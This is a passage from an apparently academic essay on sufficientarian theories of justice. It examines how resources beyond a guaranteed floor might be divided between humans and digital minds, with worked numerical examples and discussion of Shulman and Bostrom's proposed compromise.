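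If sufficiency merely weighs more than other concerns, a large difference in how responsibly two people have behaved could justify helping the one above the threshold before the one below it. Sufficiency is then one consideration among several, and Nielsen thinks this abandons the central sufficientarian conviction. If sufficiency has absolute priority, Shields faces an objection he himself raised against the pure view. Suppose the threshold is 5, and either five people can have 1,000 each and a sixth 3, or all six can have 5. Absolute priority favours giving everyone 5, which leaves five people worse off by 995 each so that the sixth can gain 2.

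Shields opts for weighted priority because he does not believe that there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other benefit. This has a drawback for humans. Suppose the five are digital minds and the sixth is a human. Under absolute priority, the human gets 5 however much the others must give up. Under weighted priority, the human's claim to 5 holds only if the digital minds would not gain too much from overriding it, and super-beneficiaries might gain an enormous amount. So moving from absolute to weighted priority makes room for a human claim on the surplus, but it also weakens the human claim to enough.

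Nielsen also argues that critics of the pure view suffer from an "illusion of numbers". If level 5 already means an autonomous life, a stable income, decent housing, good health and good schools for one's children, level 1,000 would have to mean two hundred times as much of all this, which he finds meaningless. Someone can have two hundred times as much money, but critics of sufficiency rarely think that justice is about money alone. He assumes instead that above some level, further resources do not benefit people in any way relevant to justice. The value of four loaves, for example, depends on whether the person who gets them lacks food.

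Shields replies that it is odd for numbers to matter below the threshold but not above it, and that his examples would work with smaller differences. He also points out that supporters of the pure view must accept that huge inequalities among people with enough would not matter if they existed. They cannot defend that claim by denying that such inequalities could exist, just as a utilitarian cannot defend utilitarianism by denying that slavery would maximise utility.

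Digital minds make the dispute less hypothetical. A mind that experienced a thousand years for each calendar year, or felt pleasures far beyond any human's, would be a plausible candidate for level 1,000. Nielsen's limit on benefits depends on what human lives can contain. Knight quotes a later paper in which Nielsen describes the threshold as a level at which it is "impossible for any human person to be relevantly better-off than this". If this held for humans but not for digital minds, only digital minds could benefit from the surplus in ways that count. They would then have the only remaining claims of justice, and humans would be in a worse position than if nobody had such claims.

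### Knight's objection and the cost of weights

Knight accepts that a threshold matters but objects to the absolute priority that most sufficientarians give to reaching it. He calls this the excessiveness objection. Some versions of it involve large benefits or large numbers of people, and another concerns desert. Suppose that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90, and that the threshold is 100. Absolute priority favours giving the saints 100 and the sinners 200 over giving the saints 200 and the sinners 99, because 99 leaves the sinners one unit below the threshold.

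Another version concerns people above the threshold while somebody else is below it. Suppose A and B could have 200 each and C 99, or A could have 300 and B and C 100 each. Absolute priority favours the second distribution. Compared with the first, A gains 100, B loses 100, C gains 1, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, roughly doubles.

A sufficientarian can add a principle of equality for people above the threshold, but it applies only once everybody has enough. In a population that keeps growing, somebody will probably always be slightly short. A human minority living alongside a digital majority could therefore have an egalitarian claim to the surplus and never benefit from it. Shields similarly remarks that if a theory ranks desert fifth in strict order, behind sufficiency, equality, priority and efficiency, desert will hardly ever affect a decision.

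Knight's remedy is weighted sufficientarianism, which treats providing enough as an important goal to balance against others, such as the total amount of advantage, the condition of the worse off and individual responsibility. He admits that this view is harder to specify than its rivals, because its supporters must say how steeply priority to the worse off rises, where the threshold lies, and how much reaching it counts against everything else. He illustrates the difficulty with a crude version in which the threshold is 100, each unit below it counts for 101 and each unit above it counts for 1. Giving two people 200 and 99 scores 20,199, while giving both 100 scores 20,200. On this weighted view, as on the absolute view, it is still better to give up 100 units above the threshold to gain one below it, but any weight below 100 would reverse the verdict.

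Any particular weight is hard to defend among humans, and digital minds make it harder. A weight of 100 protects the last unit of a human's floor from a digital mind that would gain 99 units by taking it, but not from one that would gain 101. Nobody knows in advance how much the most efficient digital mind could gain. One response is to keep the weights in moral theory and make the floor an absolute legal rule, on the grounds that a powerful majority should not be trusted to do the weighing. Shields's distinction between fundamental principles and the rules people derive from them allows this.

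### Raising or widening the threshold

Some sufficientarians keep their indifference to inequality above the threshold but change where the threshold lies. A low threshold, such as basic needs, leaves them indifferent to the gap between the super-rich and people who barely get by. With a high one, such as full contentment, they seem to put mild dissatisfaction in the same category as hunger. According to Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Robert Huseby responds by proposing both a minimal threshold of basic needs and a maximal one of contentment. In a later paper, Huseby distinguishes the threshold that people should reach from a level N, possibly much higher, above which no concerns of justice arise. Anyone below N has absolute priority over anyone above it.

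A high threshold N would help humans who had enough but little more, provided that the digital minds were above it. If N is one level of well-being for all, humans might never reach it and so would never lose their claims. But if N is the point at which each kind of being is content, humans might reach theirs early, while digital minds that need more to be content could still have claims after using every star within reach.

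Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, widen the threshold instead of only raising it. They hold that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, which include health, housing, education, political freedom and respectful social relations. Pressure is significant if it would impede any normal human being. Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. They can therefore answer Temkin's example of a prosperous job applicant whom an employer rejects because of race or religion. Despite his money, the applicant does not have enough, because the discrimination damages his social standing.

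They also argue that some inequalities leave people with less than enough. If a state gives aristocrats two votes each and everyone else one, the commoners have as many votes as before, but less influence and lower status. Votes, status and the social basis of self-respect are positional goods, so having enough of them may require having about as much as others. Housing is different, and they see no injustice if one person has a mansion and a yacht while another has a decent flat, as long as the yacht owner's wealth does not buy political influence or status at the other's expense.

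This would give a human minority considerable protection. Digital minds could not give themselves extra votes or treat humans as an inferior caste, however comfortable the humans were. But a human claim to a galaxy would probably fail. Axelsen and Nielsen hold that nobody can demand resources for pursuits that are not central to human life, such as hot-air ballooning or counting blades of grass, and owning a distant star system seems to be another such pursuit. Digital minds could therefore keep the surplus if it gave them no power over humans. Equal votes would not help humans much either, because one vote among a trillion has almost no influence.

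The authors anticipate the charge that their view is "an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". They reply that rival theories look alike at present because nearly all of them would first help the severely poor. The differences would become visible in a world where everyone had secure health and housing, which is the world at issue here. To test whether a complaint belongs under the threshold, suppose that digital minds owned nearly everything but could not convert it into political influence or higher status. If the complaint disappears, it was about power or standing, which freedom from duress covers. If it remains, it is about the distribution itself, and including it in the threshold would only relabel a concern for equality as a concern for sufficiency.

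Knight argues that sensitivity to relative position leads sufficientarians to oppose inequality only when it causes a shortfall. He observes that no one he discusses, including Axelsen and Nielsen, claims that every inequality causes one.

A threshold that covered every complaint would no longer work as a floor. A government can guarantee a fixed amount of food, housing and medicine without knowing how rich others are, but to guarantee that humans will have nearly as much as the richest digital minds, it would have to control what digital minds have. The more the threshold covers, the less surplus remains above it, because digital minds have the same claim to reach it.

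### A cap on holdings

The other repair adds an upper limit to the guaranteed floor. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the name limitarianism for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of resources, and Hickey argues that sufficientarians should adopt it. They already have to defend one threshold, so defending a second adds little difficulty. An upper limit would also explain which inequalities among people with enough are objectionable. Someone on $60,000 and someone on $65,000 might have no complaint against each other, while someone on $15,000, just above the lower threshold, would have one against someone on $1,000,000.

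Hickey gives two main arguments for limiting wealth. The money that the very rich spend on luxuries could meet other people's urgent needs, and great wealth buys political influence that undermines democracy. When every human and digital mind has enough, only the argument about democracy still applies. It supports limits on wealth that owners can turn into power, such as control over energy, computing or the press on Earth. It would support limits on owning uninhabited planets only if the owners could use them to rule anyone.

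He also argues, more speculatively, that sufficientarians are already committed to some limit. If 10 people share 30 units of resources and each is guaranteed 2, nobody can hold more than 12, since the other nine must have 18 between them. This is correct, but the limit gives little protection because it is whatever remains after everyone else has the minimum. If resources grew to 10,000 units, one holder could have 9,982 while the others still had 2 each.

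Another problem is that principles of justice may apply only under certain conditions. Following Hume and John Rawls, Hickey describes these as moderate scarcity among individuals of roughly similar powers, who can block one another's plans. He suspects that Crisp's wine case falls outside these conditions because nobody in it lacks anything important. Hickey thinks that even in a galaxy-rich society, desire and competition for status would keep resources scarce. The condition of similar powers is more worrying for humans. A minority that could not obstruct a digital majority would not meet it, and on this view the majority's gifts would be charity rather than justice. Anyone who thinks humans would still have rights in that position has to reject the condition.

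A cap on how much each digital mind can own is difficult to apply in practice because digital minds can be copied. If the law allowed each mind a million units, a mind that wanted more could copy itself, and together the copies could hold everything without any of them exceeding the limit. A cap on the combined holdings of a mind and its copies would prevent this, but it would require rules about when a copy becomes a separate individual with claims of its own. A cap also does not determine who gets the excess. When nobody has unmet needs, the excess could go to humans, to other digital minds below the limit, or to nobody.

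A limit on what digital minds may hold as a group would avoid the problem of copies. But if they could hold at most nine-tenths of all resources, the remaining tenth would either be a human share or go unused. A group limit is also open to the earlier charge of species privilege, unless its supporters would apply the same limit to humans wherever humans were the dominant majority.

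## Arguments for protecting future options

A limit on what digital minds may hold as a group could keep part of the world's resources available to anyone who later finds a reason to want them, though leaving them unused looks wasteful. Once a star system is occupied, for example, it is no longer available. People who have enough today may therefore still lose something if they have no claim on future resources. The arguments for such a claim draw on work about autonomy, decisions under uncertainty and justice between generations, very little of which concerns digital minds.

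### An adequate range of options

Joseph Raz, from whom Shields took the idea of satiable principles, also wrote an influential account of autonomy. On this account, autonomous people partly shape their own lives, which requires an adequate range of options. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive, but where all his choices are trivial. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that the man fell in through bad luck, without anyone pushing or tricking him. He still can't lead his life on his own terms.

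A floor that respects autonomy must therefore provide choices as well as food. Raz's test of adequate choices starts from human drives to move about, use the senses and occupy the mind. People need options that let them, throughout their lives, "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", and let them decline to develop any of those capacities. A generous floor could pass this test even if humans owned nothing beyond Earth. Many people have led autonomous lives, though nobody has ever had the option of living near another star.

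Wall thinks the test is too easy. The Old Order Amish pass it, although he doubts their community gives its members an adequate range of options. He puts more weight on what he calls vital options, which people need to continue the lives they have already chosen. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs farming to remain possible, and a wide choice of other jobs may not replace it.

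If digital minds made human farms, trades and towns unworkable, an income would not restore them, and the people who had built their lives around them would lose vital options. Hardly anyone has built a life around settling another galaxy, so the autonomy argument supports protecting existing human ways of life on Earth more strongly than it supports a claim to space.

Wall also distinguishes an interest in an option from a claim to it. An interest becomes a claim only if it is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others. For example, keeping family farms in business might cost too much. He adds that a society that refuses to pay should still admit that some of its members lack the options they need.

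If generous digital minds predicted what humans would choose and provided it, humans might still lack control over their lives. Wall, borrowing from the economist Amartya Sen, describes someone who gets what he would have chosen, because he would have chosen it, but has no say in whether he gets it. Wall thinks such a person lacks control over his life, even if he is satisfied with it. Humans in that position would need the power to make decisions, which a larger allowance would not give them.

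The guardians might also remove options they considered wrong. Raz held that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. A digital majority might consider human expansion immoral because it displaced minds with better lives, and conclude that forbidding it took nothing of value from humans. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds Raz's dismissal of bad options too strong, and Wall agrees that people can have an interest in an option that would be wrong to take. But Wall does not think they have a claim to it, so humans would still have to show that their expansion wronged nobody.

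### How much autonomy is sufficient

In *Just Enough*, Shields bases one threshold on the autonomy people need to form their beliefs freely. On this account, people have enough autonomy when they are well informed, can give reasons for their views and are inclined to deliberate with others in public.

Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, is sympathetic to Shields's view but objects that it does not specify the threshold. A person can be completely free from coercion, but options and powers of deliberation have no such natural limit. At some point an extra option might make no practical difference to anyone, but then there would be no reason to provide more autonomy above that point, and Shields would have to accept the negative thesis again.

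Huseby also examines lower levels that Shields seems to suggest. One is the level at which others can respect a person's answer about whether she wants more autonomy. Huseby objects that severely oppressed people with very few options could reach that level, because they know that they want more. A human minority confined to a few comfortable cities could also reach it.

Shields replies that a moral principle can be true even if it is vague. For Shields, the level is whatever the social conditions of freedom require, and some valuable options lie above it because they would not make anyone freer. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but a law that sets resources aside for humans must specify how much.

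On this standard, a human community with good schools, reliable information and tolerant neighbours would probably have sufficient autonomy even if it could never leave Earth. The principle would do more to protect humans from digital minds that controlled what they read and heard. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, asks how accessible opportunities for valuable choice should be and worries about people whose self-deception limits their freedom. A minority might, for example, persuade itself that it had never wanted more than its floor. Shields answers that the duty to deliberate with others guards against some self-deception, and that self-deception encouraged by laws or policies may not really be *self*-deception.

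### Four options and what they require

Humans who want more descendants need resources that grow with their numbers. If eight billion people increased by 1% a year, there would be roughly 170 trillion after a thousand years, about 21,000 times as many. At a tenth of that rate, the same increase would take ten thousand years. No fixed reserve could support such growth forever. If instead every new person had a right to the floor, humans could enlarge their claim on the surplus by having children.

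Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that rapid copying could make claims to transfers "effectively insatiable". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively infer that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. They would allow separate rules for minds that can copy themselves. But if the reason for limiting digital minds' reproduction is that they would use up everyone else's resources, it also applies to humans who multiply without limit.

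Casal offers a more modest basis for a human claim. She argues that some people need to have children, but that one or two may be enough to satisfy the need. If people had only the children they needed, the population would shrink. She also thinks that each generation must leave enough for *enough* others, so that humanity can continue what it has begun. That supports a claim to resources for a lasting human population, perhaps including room to recover from a disaster, but not for endless growth. Her arguments against needless births depend largely on the risk that children will not have enough and on the damage to nature, so they would be weaker in a rich civilisation with many empty planets.

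Settling beyond Earth requires a destination, transport, energy and permission to use them. Money can buy transport, but not a destination if every owner refuses to sell. A small group could settle in one suitable star system, while a claim to whole galaxies makes sense only if the settlers expect their descendants to fill them. Protecting the option to settle could therefore require few resources if it were separated from the option of unlimited growth.

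Radical enhancement and uploading require computing power, medical technology and a legal rule about who still counts as human. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a person's brain could be conscious and that the person could survive as the emulation. If they are right, humans could gain some of the advantages of digital minds, although Shulman and Bostrom note that radical changes to human psychology might destroy people's identities or other things they value. Uploaded people might need much less for a good life, but they would also be easier to copy. They would have little use for guaranteed food and housing, so a government would have to guarantee them computing time instead. Some proposals would offer these posthuman paths to everyone.

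Finally, people may change their minds about how much is enough. Suppose a treaty sets the floor when a good life lasts eighty years, and medicine later makes it possible to live for eight hundred. People could reasonably say that the old amount was no longer enough. They would need a procedure for reopening the treaty and uncommitted resources to raise the floor. Of the four options, this one depends most on the surplus, because nobody can say in advance what the extra resources would be for.

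### Allocations that nobody can reverse

Casal compares damaging nature to a stranger redecorating someone's house while the owner is away, using the owner's money, and covering the garden in concrete. She writes that pristine places are full of potential, but that turning them into car parks tends to leave that potential "irreversibly narrowed down". Many of her reasons for conservation concern living things, but her point about potential also applies to a lifeless asteroid, which could become a habitat, a telescope or computer chips.

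Population growth among digital minds, like physical changes, could close off human options. Suppose that digital minds receive the surplus and copy themselves until each copy has just enough and no surplus remains. If humans later decide that they need more, they must take it from minds that would then fall below the threshold. The positive thesis, which originally favored no particular allocation of the surplus, would now favor keeping this one. Humans who wanted to keep their options would therefore have to object before the copying began.

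Even if humans and digital minds had goodwill toward each other, they might regret deciding too early. For example, suppose one unit of surplus is available over two periods. Digital minds gain 1 from it in each period they use it. Humans can't use it in the first period, but there is a 30% chance that they will want it in the second, when they would gain 5 from it. If digital minds take it in the first period, they can't return it. If everyone waits, they can decide in the second period, when they know whether humans want it.

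| Decision in the first period | Humans want it (30%) | Humans do not (70%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to digital minds | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Give it to humans permanently | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hold it and decide later | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |

Holding the unit is best, even though giving it to digital minds would be better than giving it to humans permanently. Economists call the advantage of holding option value, and it comes entirely from learning something before deciding. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that humans will want the unit is above 25%.

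The length of the delay matters more. If the first period is so short that digital minds would gain only 0.01 by using the unit immediately, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.25%. In space, any starlight that nobody collects during the delay is lost. But the Sun will shine for roughly five billion more years, and waiting ten thousand years would waste only about a 500,000th of that time. A short pause before dividing the stars would be easier to defend than a permanent reserve.

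The example also shows a weakness in the argument for keeping humans' options open. If digital minds got 6 from the unit in each period, they would benefit more than humans even if humans wanted it, so waiting would gain nothing. When a decision-maker counts only total benefit, option value protects humans from super-beneficiaries only if humans might turn out to benefit more. Otherwise humans need a separate claim, such as the fairness that Temkin invokes for his less lucky daughter.

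A pure sufficientarian would be indifferent between all three decisions if everyone had enough in every case. But if the 5 stands for relief from an unforeseen shortfall, the positive thesis gives a reason to hold something back. Under absolute priority, however, even a tiny chance of a shortfall might justify an enormous reserve. A plausible version therefore has to weigh the size of the risk against the size of the reserve needed to insure against it. Digital minds could ask for the same insurance.

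### What one generation leaves the next

Casal explains why sufficiency has fared better in debates about future generations than in debates about contemporaries. Equality is hard to apply when nobody knows how many people will exist, and present choices help determine who they will be. A principle that adds up benefits may require huge sacrifices, since there could be over a billion future people for every person alive now. Requiring each generation to leave the next enough is simpler.

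But this simple rule allows the first generation to use up everything above the threshold that later generations might want. Casal finds that even less plausible than indifference to inequality among people alive at the same time, because it affects more people and the risks are larger. The rule is also indeterminate, since how much is enough depends on how many people there will be. Future people could have enough while living like astronauts, with pills for food and "not a bird in sight". The rule would also allow later generations to become steadily worse off, as long as they stayed above the threshold.

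The United Nations commission on sustainable development chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a Norwegian politician, asked people to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. This rule can require little. Brundtland later supported Norwegian whaling, arguing that enough whales would remain. Casal concludes that she was consistent, because future people could meet their needs without whales. By the same reasoning, humans who could meet their needs on Earth would have no complaint if earlier generations gave away the rest of the universe.

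A stricter duty would require each generation to leave the means of improvement as well. Casal quotes Sen's proposal to preserve the capability of future people to have "similar or more freedoms". The word "more" matters because a fixed income in a fully occupied universe might preserve all the freedoms people have now but keep them from gaining others. But unclaimed land is only one means of improvement, and knowledge, good institutions and new technology might be more useful. If digital minds took the stars and gave humans cures for every disease, many people would consider it a fair exchange.

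Casal's case against treating nature as replaceable suggests a limit to such exchanges. She imagines Neolithic people who find that earlier visitors polluted the natural waterholes. They have a strong complaint about the pollution, but they could not complain that the visitors failed to leave ready-made axes. Perhaps people may object when others destroy what nobody made, even though they have no right to new inventions. Later humans would then have some complaint if earlier ones had signed away every star, whatever technology they received in return. That complaint would be weaker than the one about the waterholes, because people need drinking water and there are a great many stars.

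John Rawls gives only limited support to a human reserve. He thought that each generation should save until society could support just institutions, and that net saving could then stop. Humans with a secure floor and just institutions on Earth might already have reached that point. But he also wanted principles that each generation could wish earlier ones had followed, and Casal thinks "first come, first served" fails that test. A generation that arrived to find everything taken would probably not wish earlier ones had followed that rule.

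In 1848, John Stuart Mill looked forward to a stationary state, with a constant population and stock of capital, in which people would cultivate their minds instead of trying to get richer. On his account, a human minority with enough could be in the best condition for human nature, but only if nobody had reason to fear being pushed back by other people's efforts to get ahead. A stationary minority beside a rapidly growing digital majority could not count on that.

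Present humans might freely sell their claim to the stars for a comfortable income, which raises the question of whether one generation can decide this for all later ones. Wall distinguishes living autonomously, which means continuing to make one's own decisions, from living in a way that one once chose autonomously. He prefers the first and accepts that it limits how far people may bind their own futures, though it still allows commitments such as marriage. The limit should be tighter when people bind their descendants, who had no part in the choice. Leasing the stars, with a set date for renegotiation, would respect this limit better than selling them.

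### The cost of holding resources back

Leaving options unused deprives digital minds of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Energy reserved for a billion future humans could then sustain 120 billion digital minds for the same length of time, and some of those minds might have better lives than any human.

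Whether that is a loss to anybody depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that some reasonable moral views count adding happy individuals as good, while others count it as neutral. On the neutral view, nobody is worse off if 120 billion minds never exist. Even on this view, though, a reserve would deprive existing digital minds of resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these minds could buy more hardware and so live through more subjective years in each calendar year.

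Leasing the reserved energy to digital minds until humans asked for it would leave less of it unused, and the lease could forbid the tenants to create copies that depended on it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in surviving, so digital tenants might be easier to move than human ones. They would still need another computer to run on. If digital minds had filled every other site, ending the lease could mean deleting the tenants, which a decent human government would probably not do.

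Sufficientarians might prefer to widen the threshold for having enough to include these options, as Raz's test already does for ordinary human activities. This would work for limited options, such as one chance to upload or the right to join a settlement, but not for unlimited growth, because a threshold that included unlimited growth could never be met. A digital mind's wish to copy itself is also similar enough to a human's wish for descendants that anyone who guaranteed humans unlimited descendants would have to explain why digital minds deserved less. Casal notes that a rule requiring extra resources to protect everyone equally against future shortfalls would no longer reject equality above the threshold.

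The hardest question is whether present humans may reserve galaxies for people who may never exist. Some future humans will almost certainly exist whatever happens to the galaxies, even though nobody knows who they will be, and a duty to leave them options is no stranger than a duty to leave them clean water. Others would exist only if humans settled the reserve, and if that never happens, they will never exist to be deprived of anything. Population growth is therefore a poor reason for a reserve unless creating more humans is good in itself, and anyone who believes that must also count the extra digital minds the same resources could support.

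Digital minds that do not yet exist have no better claim to the remaining resources than humans do. Casal argues that once everyone has enough, their claims are symmetrical, and that letting the first arrivals take the rest introduces an arbitrary difference. She adds that people can know they don't need something, but can't be sure that future people won't need it. This supports holding back some resources for both groups rather than giving them to humans in advance. A neutral reserve could release star systems gradually, as humans and digital minds learn what they want.

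The value of such an arrangement depends on whether it will last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable protections. A right to renegotiate in five hundred years would need to be even more stable, and humans would have to enforce it after losing most of their bargaining power.

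## Calculations of what humans keep under each rule

How much humans would have left to bargain over depends on the rule that divides the surplus. A small hypothetical world shows how much the rules differ. It has 1,000,000 units of resources, 100 humans who need 10 units each to have enough, and 10,000 digital minds who need 1 unit each, so humans are about 1% of the population. These figures are invented for illustration.

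Bringing everyone up to the threshold takes 1,000 units for the humans and 10,000 for the digital minds. That leaves a surplus of 989,000 units, so the guarantee of enough determines how only 1.1% of the resources are distributed.

### One world under different rules

A pure sufficientarian accepts any division that leaves nobody short. Digital minds could take the whole surplus, leaving humans with 0.1% of all resources, or 10 units each. Humans could also take the whole surplus and hold 99%, or 9,900 units each.

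A utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, so the division depends on how much good each extra unit of resources does. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, which means that doubling what someone has always adds the same amount of welfare. Going from 10 units to 20 helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. If humans and digital minds gain equally from a doubling, the next unit always does the most good for whoever has least, so the utilitarian gives everyone an equal share of about 99 units. Humans then hold 1% of the resources because they are 1% of the population.

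But 99 units is 9.9 times the threshold for a human and 99 times the threshold for a digital mind. An egalitarian who measures welfare in multiples of the threshold would raise everyone to the same multiple. Bringing the whole population to the threshold takes 11,000 units, so a million units can bring everyone to about 91 times the threshold. Each human then gets 909 units, and humans together hold 9.1% of the total.

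Prioritarianism can give any result between these two, depending on how steeply its weights fall as recipients become better off. Suppose the weight of a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of how many times over the recipient has enough, so that a benefit to somebody with twice enough counts a quarter as much as the same benefit to somebody with just enough. Each human would then get about 307 units.

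Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, compare sufficientarianism with prospect utilitarianism, a rival that Chung proposed in 2017. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate gains and losses relative to a reference point, and uses each person's threshold as that point. An extra unit counts for more as a person approaches the threshold from below, and for less and less once they are above it. A prospect utilitarian adds up the resulting values across people. Distance from the threshold counts the same way for everyone, so when there is plenty for all, the total is greatest if everyone is equally far above their own threshold. In the hypothetical world, that means meeting everyone's needs and dividing the surplus equally, which leaves each individual 97.9 units above their threshold.

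| Rule | Each human | Each digital mind | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, with the surplus going to digital minds | 10 | 99.9 | 0.1% |
| Greatest total welfare, equal gains | 99 | 99 | 1.0% |
| Prospect utilitarianism | 107.9 | 98.9 | 1.1% |
| Priority to the worse off, weights as above | 307 | 96.9 | 3.1% |
| Equal welfare, in multiples of enough | 909 | 90.9 | 9.1% |
| Floor, with the surplus going to humans | 9,900 | 1 | 99% |

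Except in the last row, a digital mind has between 91 and 100 units under every rule, while a human's holding varies by a factor of about 90. Each member of a majority this large gives up little when the group is generous to a small minority. The majority can also keep everything above the floor, though each member will gain very little by doing so.

The 9.1% depends heavily on how few resources a digital mind needs. If each needed as much as a human, equal welfare would mean equal resources, and humans would get 1%. At the 120-to-1 ratio implied by Shulman and Bostrom's energy figures, the 100 humans would get about 55%. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, points out that Shulman and Bostrom call it "plausible" that digital minds could subsist on so little, but offer little argument and cite no source. Apart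 from giving humans the whole surplus, equal welfare is the most generous rule for them in the table, and it rests on an assumption that few people have checked.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources in nine ways, including through cheap upkeep and extra speed. Designers could also leave out boredom and tolerance, which weaken human pleasures.

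Designers might even make a digital mind's pleasures stronger than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom reason that evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters that much. A designed mind need not have this imbalance. On theories that identify well-being with satisfied preferences, designers could produce well-being with far fewer resources by building a mind whose strongest wish is that at least fourteen stars exist.

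The critique for Arb Research raises doubts about some of this. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life on theories that value a balance of different goods. The critique also argues that rapid copying, which Shulman and Bostrom list among the paths to super-beneficiary status, does not make any individual mind better at turning resources into well-being. In the hypothetical world, digital minds get 99% of the resources under the equal-gains rule even though none of them is a super-beneficiary.

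Suppose each doubling of resources adds ten times as much to a digital mind's welfare as to a human's. A utilitarian would then give each digital mind ten times as much as each human. Each human would get 9.99 units, just short of the 10 that count as enough, and a floor would raise that to 10. If digital minds gained a hundred times as much from each doubling, humans would get about 1 unit each without the floor and still 10 with it. In this world, a floor protects humans against a utilitarian only once digital minds are about ten times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. Below that level, the utilitarian rule gives humans more than the floor requires.

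Logarithmic utility favors humans because it makes the last few units anyone has extremely valuable. But Shulman and Bostrom expect a digital mind's gains from running faster to be roughly proportional to cost at first, so the first extra years would benefit it about as much as later ones. They conclude that a simple utilitarian should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. They do not endorse this, and look for a compromise.

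### A compromise at one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian who cares about total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it "may also be 90+% as desirable" as giving humans everything, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's.

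If both estimates are right, each side gives up little and insures itself against losing everything. People who are unsure which moral theory is correct have a similar reason to prefer the compromise. Shulman and Bostrom admit that describing such a future is easier than stopping one side from trampling the other later.

In the hypothetical world, the compromise would be a disaster for humans. They would get one part in ten thousand of the million units, which is 100 units, or 1 for each human, a tenth of enough. If the population stayed the same and total resources grew, the human portion would reach the floor when the total reached 10 million units. At a billion units, each human would have 1,000, a hundred times enough.

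In the real economy, too, one part in ten thousand would equal everything humans now receive only once the economy was ten thousand times its present size. Shulman and Bostrom assume wealth on that scale and far beyond it, so this does not refute them. But a treaty that fixed the percentage before the economy had grown that much would leave people destitute in the meantime. Such a treaty would need to promise humans the floor or the percentage, whichever was larger.

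### Is 0.01% nearly as good as everything?

The critique for Arb Research also objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where the 90% comes from. A very productive economy does not by itself make one part in ten thousand of its resources nearly as good for humans as the whole. The critique suggests that they may be implicitly relying on diminishing returns, the idea that further resources do people little good once they have a very high standard of living.

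Even if welfare grows only with the logarithm of resources, humans can lose much of it under the compromise. Suppose welfare is zero when a person has exactly enough, and each human would have 100 million times enough if humanity owned everything. That is eight tenfold increases above the threshold. Cutting the human share to 0.01% removes four of them, so the compromise is half as good as owning everything. For it to be 90% as good, the four lost increases would have to be a tenth of the total, so each human would have to start with forty tenfold increases, or 10⁴⁰ times enough.

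Counting from the threshold gives a life with exactly enough a score of zero, though such a life is surely worth something. If it were worth as much as 32 further tenfold increases, someone with eight such increases would score 40, and losing four would leave 36, or 90%. The 90% figure is therefore defensible for people who think having enough is already most of what matters in a life. This is close to the sufficientarian view, and people who hold it would need little persuading that humans can do without the galaxies.

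Human welfare might also have a ceiling. Suppose that a person gets half of the possible gains above the threshold by having twice enough, and nine-tenths by having ten times enough. The compromise is then 90% as good as owning everything once it gives each human 100 units, which takes 100 million units in total in the hypothetical world. The claim is easy to satisfy if there is a ceiling, but the dispute is about whether there is one.

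Bostrom had earlier doubted that human gains flatten as resources grow. The critique cites his essay on delays to space colonisation, where he wrote that future technology might offer humans new and expensive ways to reach very high well-being, so large increases in resources could keep making a large difference to them. The critique does not accuse him of contradicting himself, since he was tentative both times. But if human gains did not flatten at all, having 0.01% of the resources would be only 0.01% as good as having everything. Human enhancement makes this possibility hard to dismiss, because an uploaded person could buy extra speed as a digital mind can, and so would still have something to spend money on.

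### Three minimum levels

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that all of humanity should have a significant share of the gains if things go well. They offer three minimum levels and call the cases for them "plausible but decreasingly strong".

The best-supported proposal is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of posthuman paths of development. This is still a floor, so a sufficientarian with a high threshold could accept it without giving up the negative thesis. The share of resources it uses depends on the size of the economy. If a fantastically good life took a hundred times as much as a sufficient one, the floor would use 10% of the million units in the hypothetical world, but only 0.01% of a billion units.

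The next level would give everybody at least one quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. For eight billion people this comes to 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of what humans get under the compromise. Each person's portion is a fraction of the total, so it grows as the total grows. Because the right belongs to individuals, humanity's combined claim also grows with its population. A hundred billion people would be entitled to 0.01%, and a quadrillion people to everything. If digital minds had the same right, it could be honored for at most a quadrillion humans and digital minds combined, and copying might reach that number quickly.

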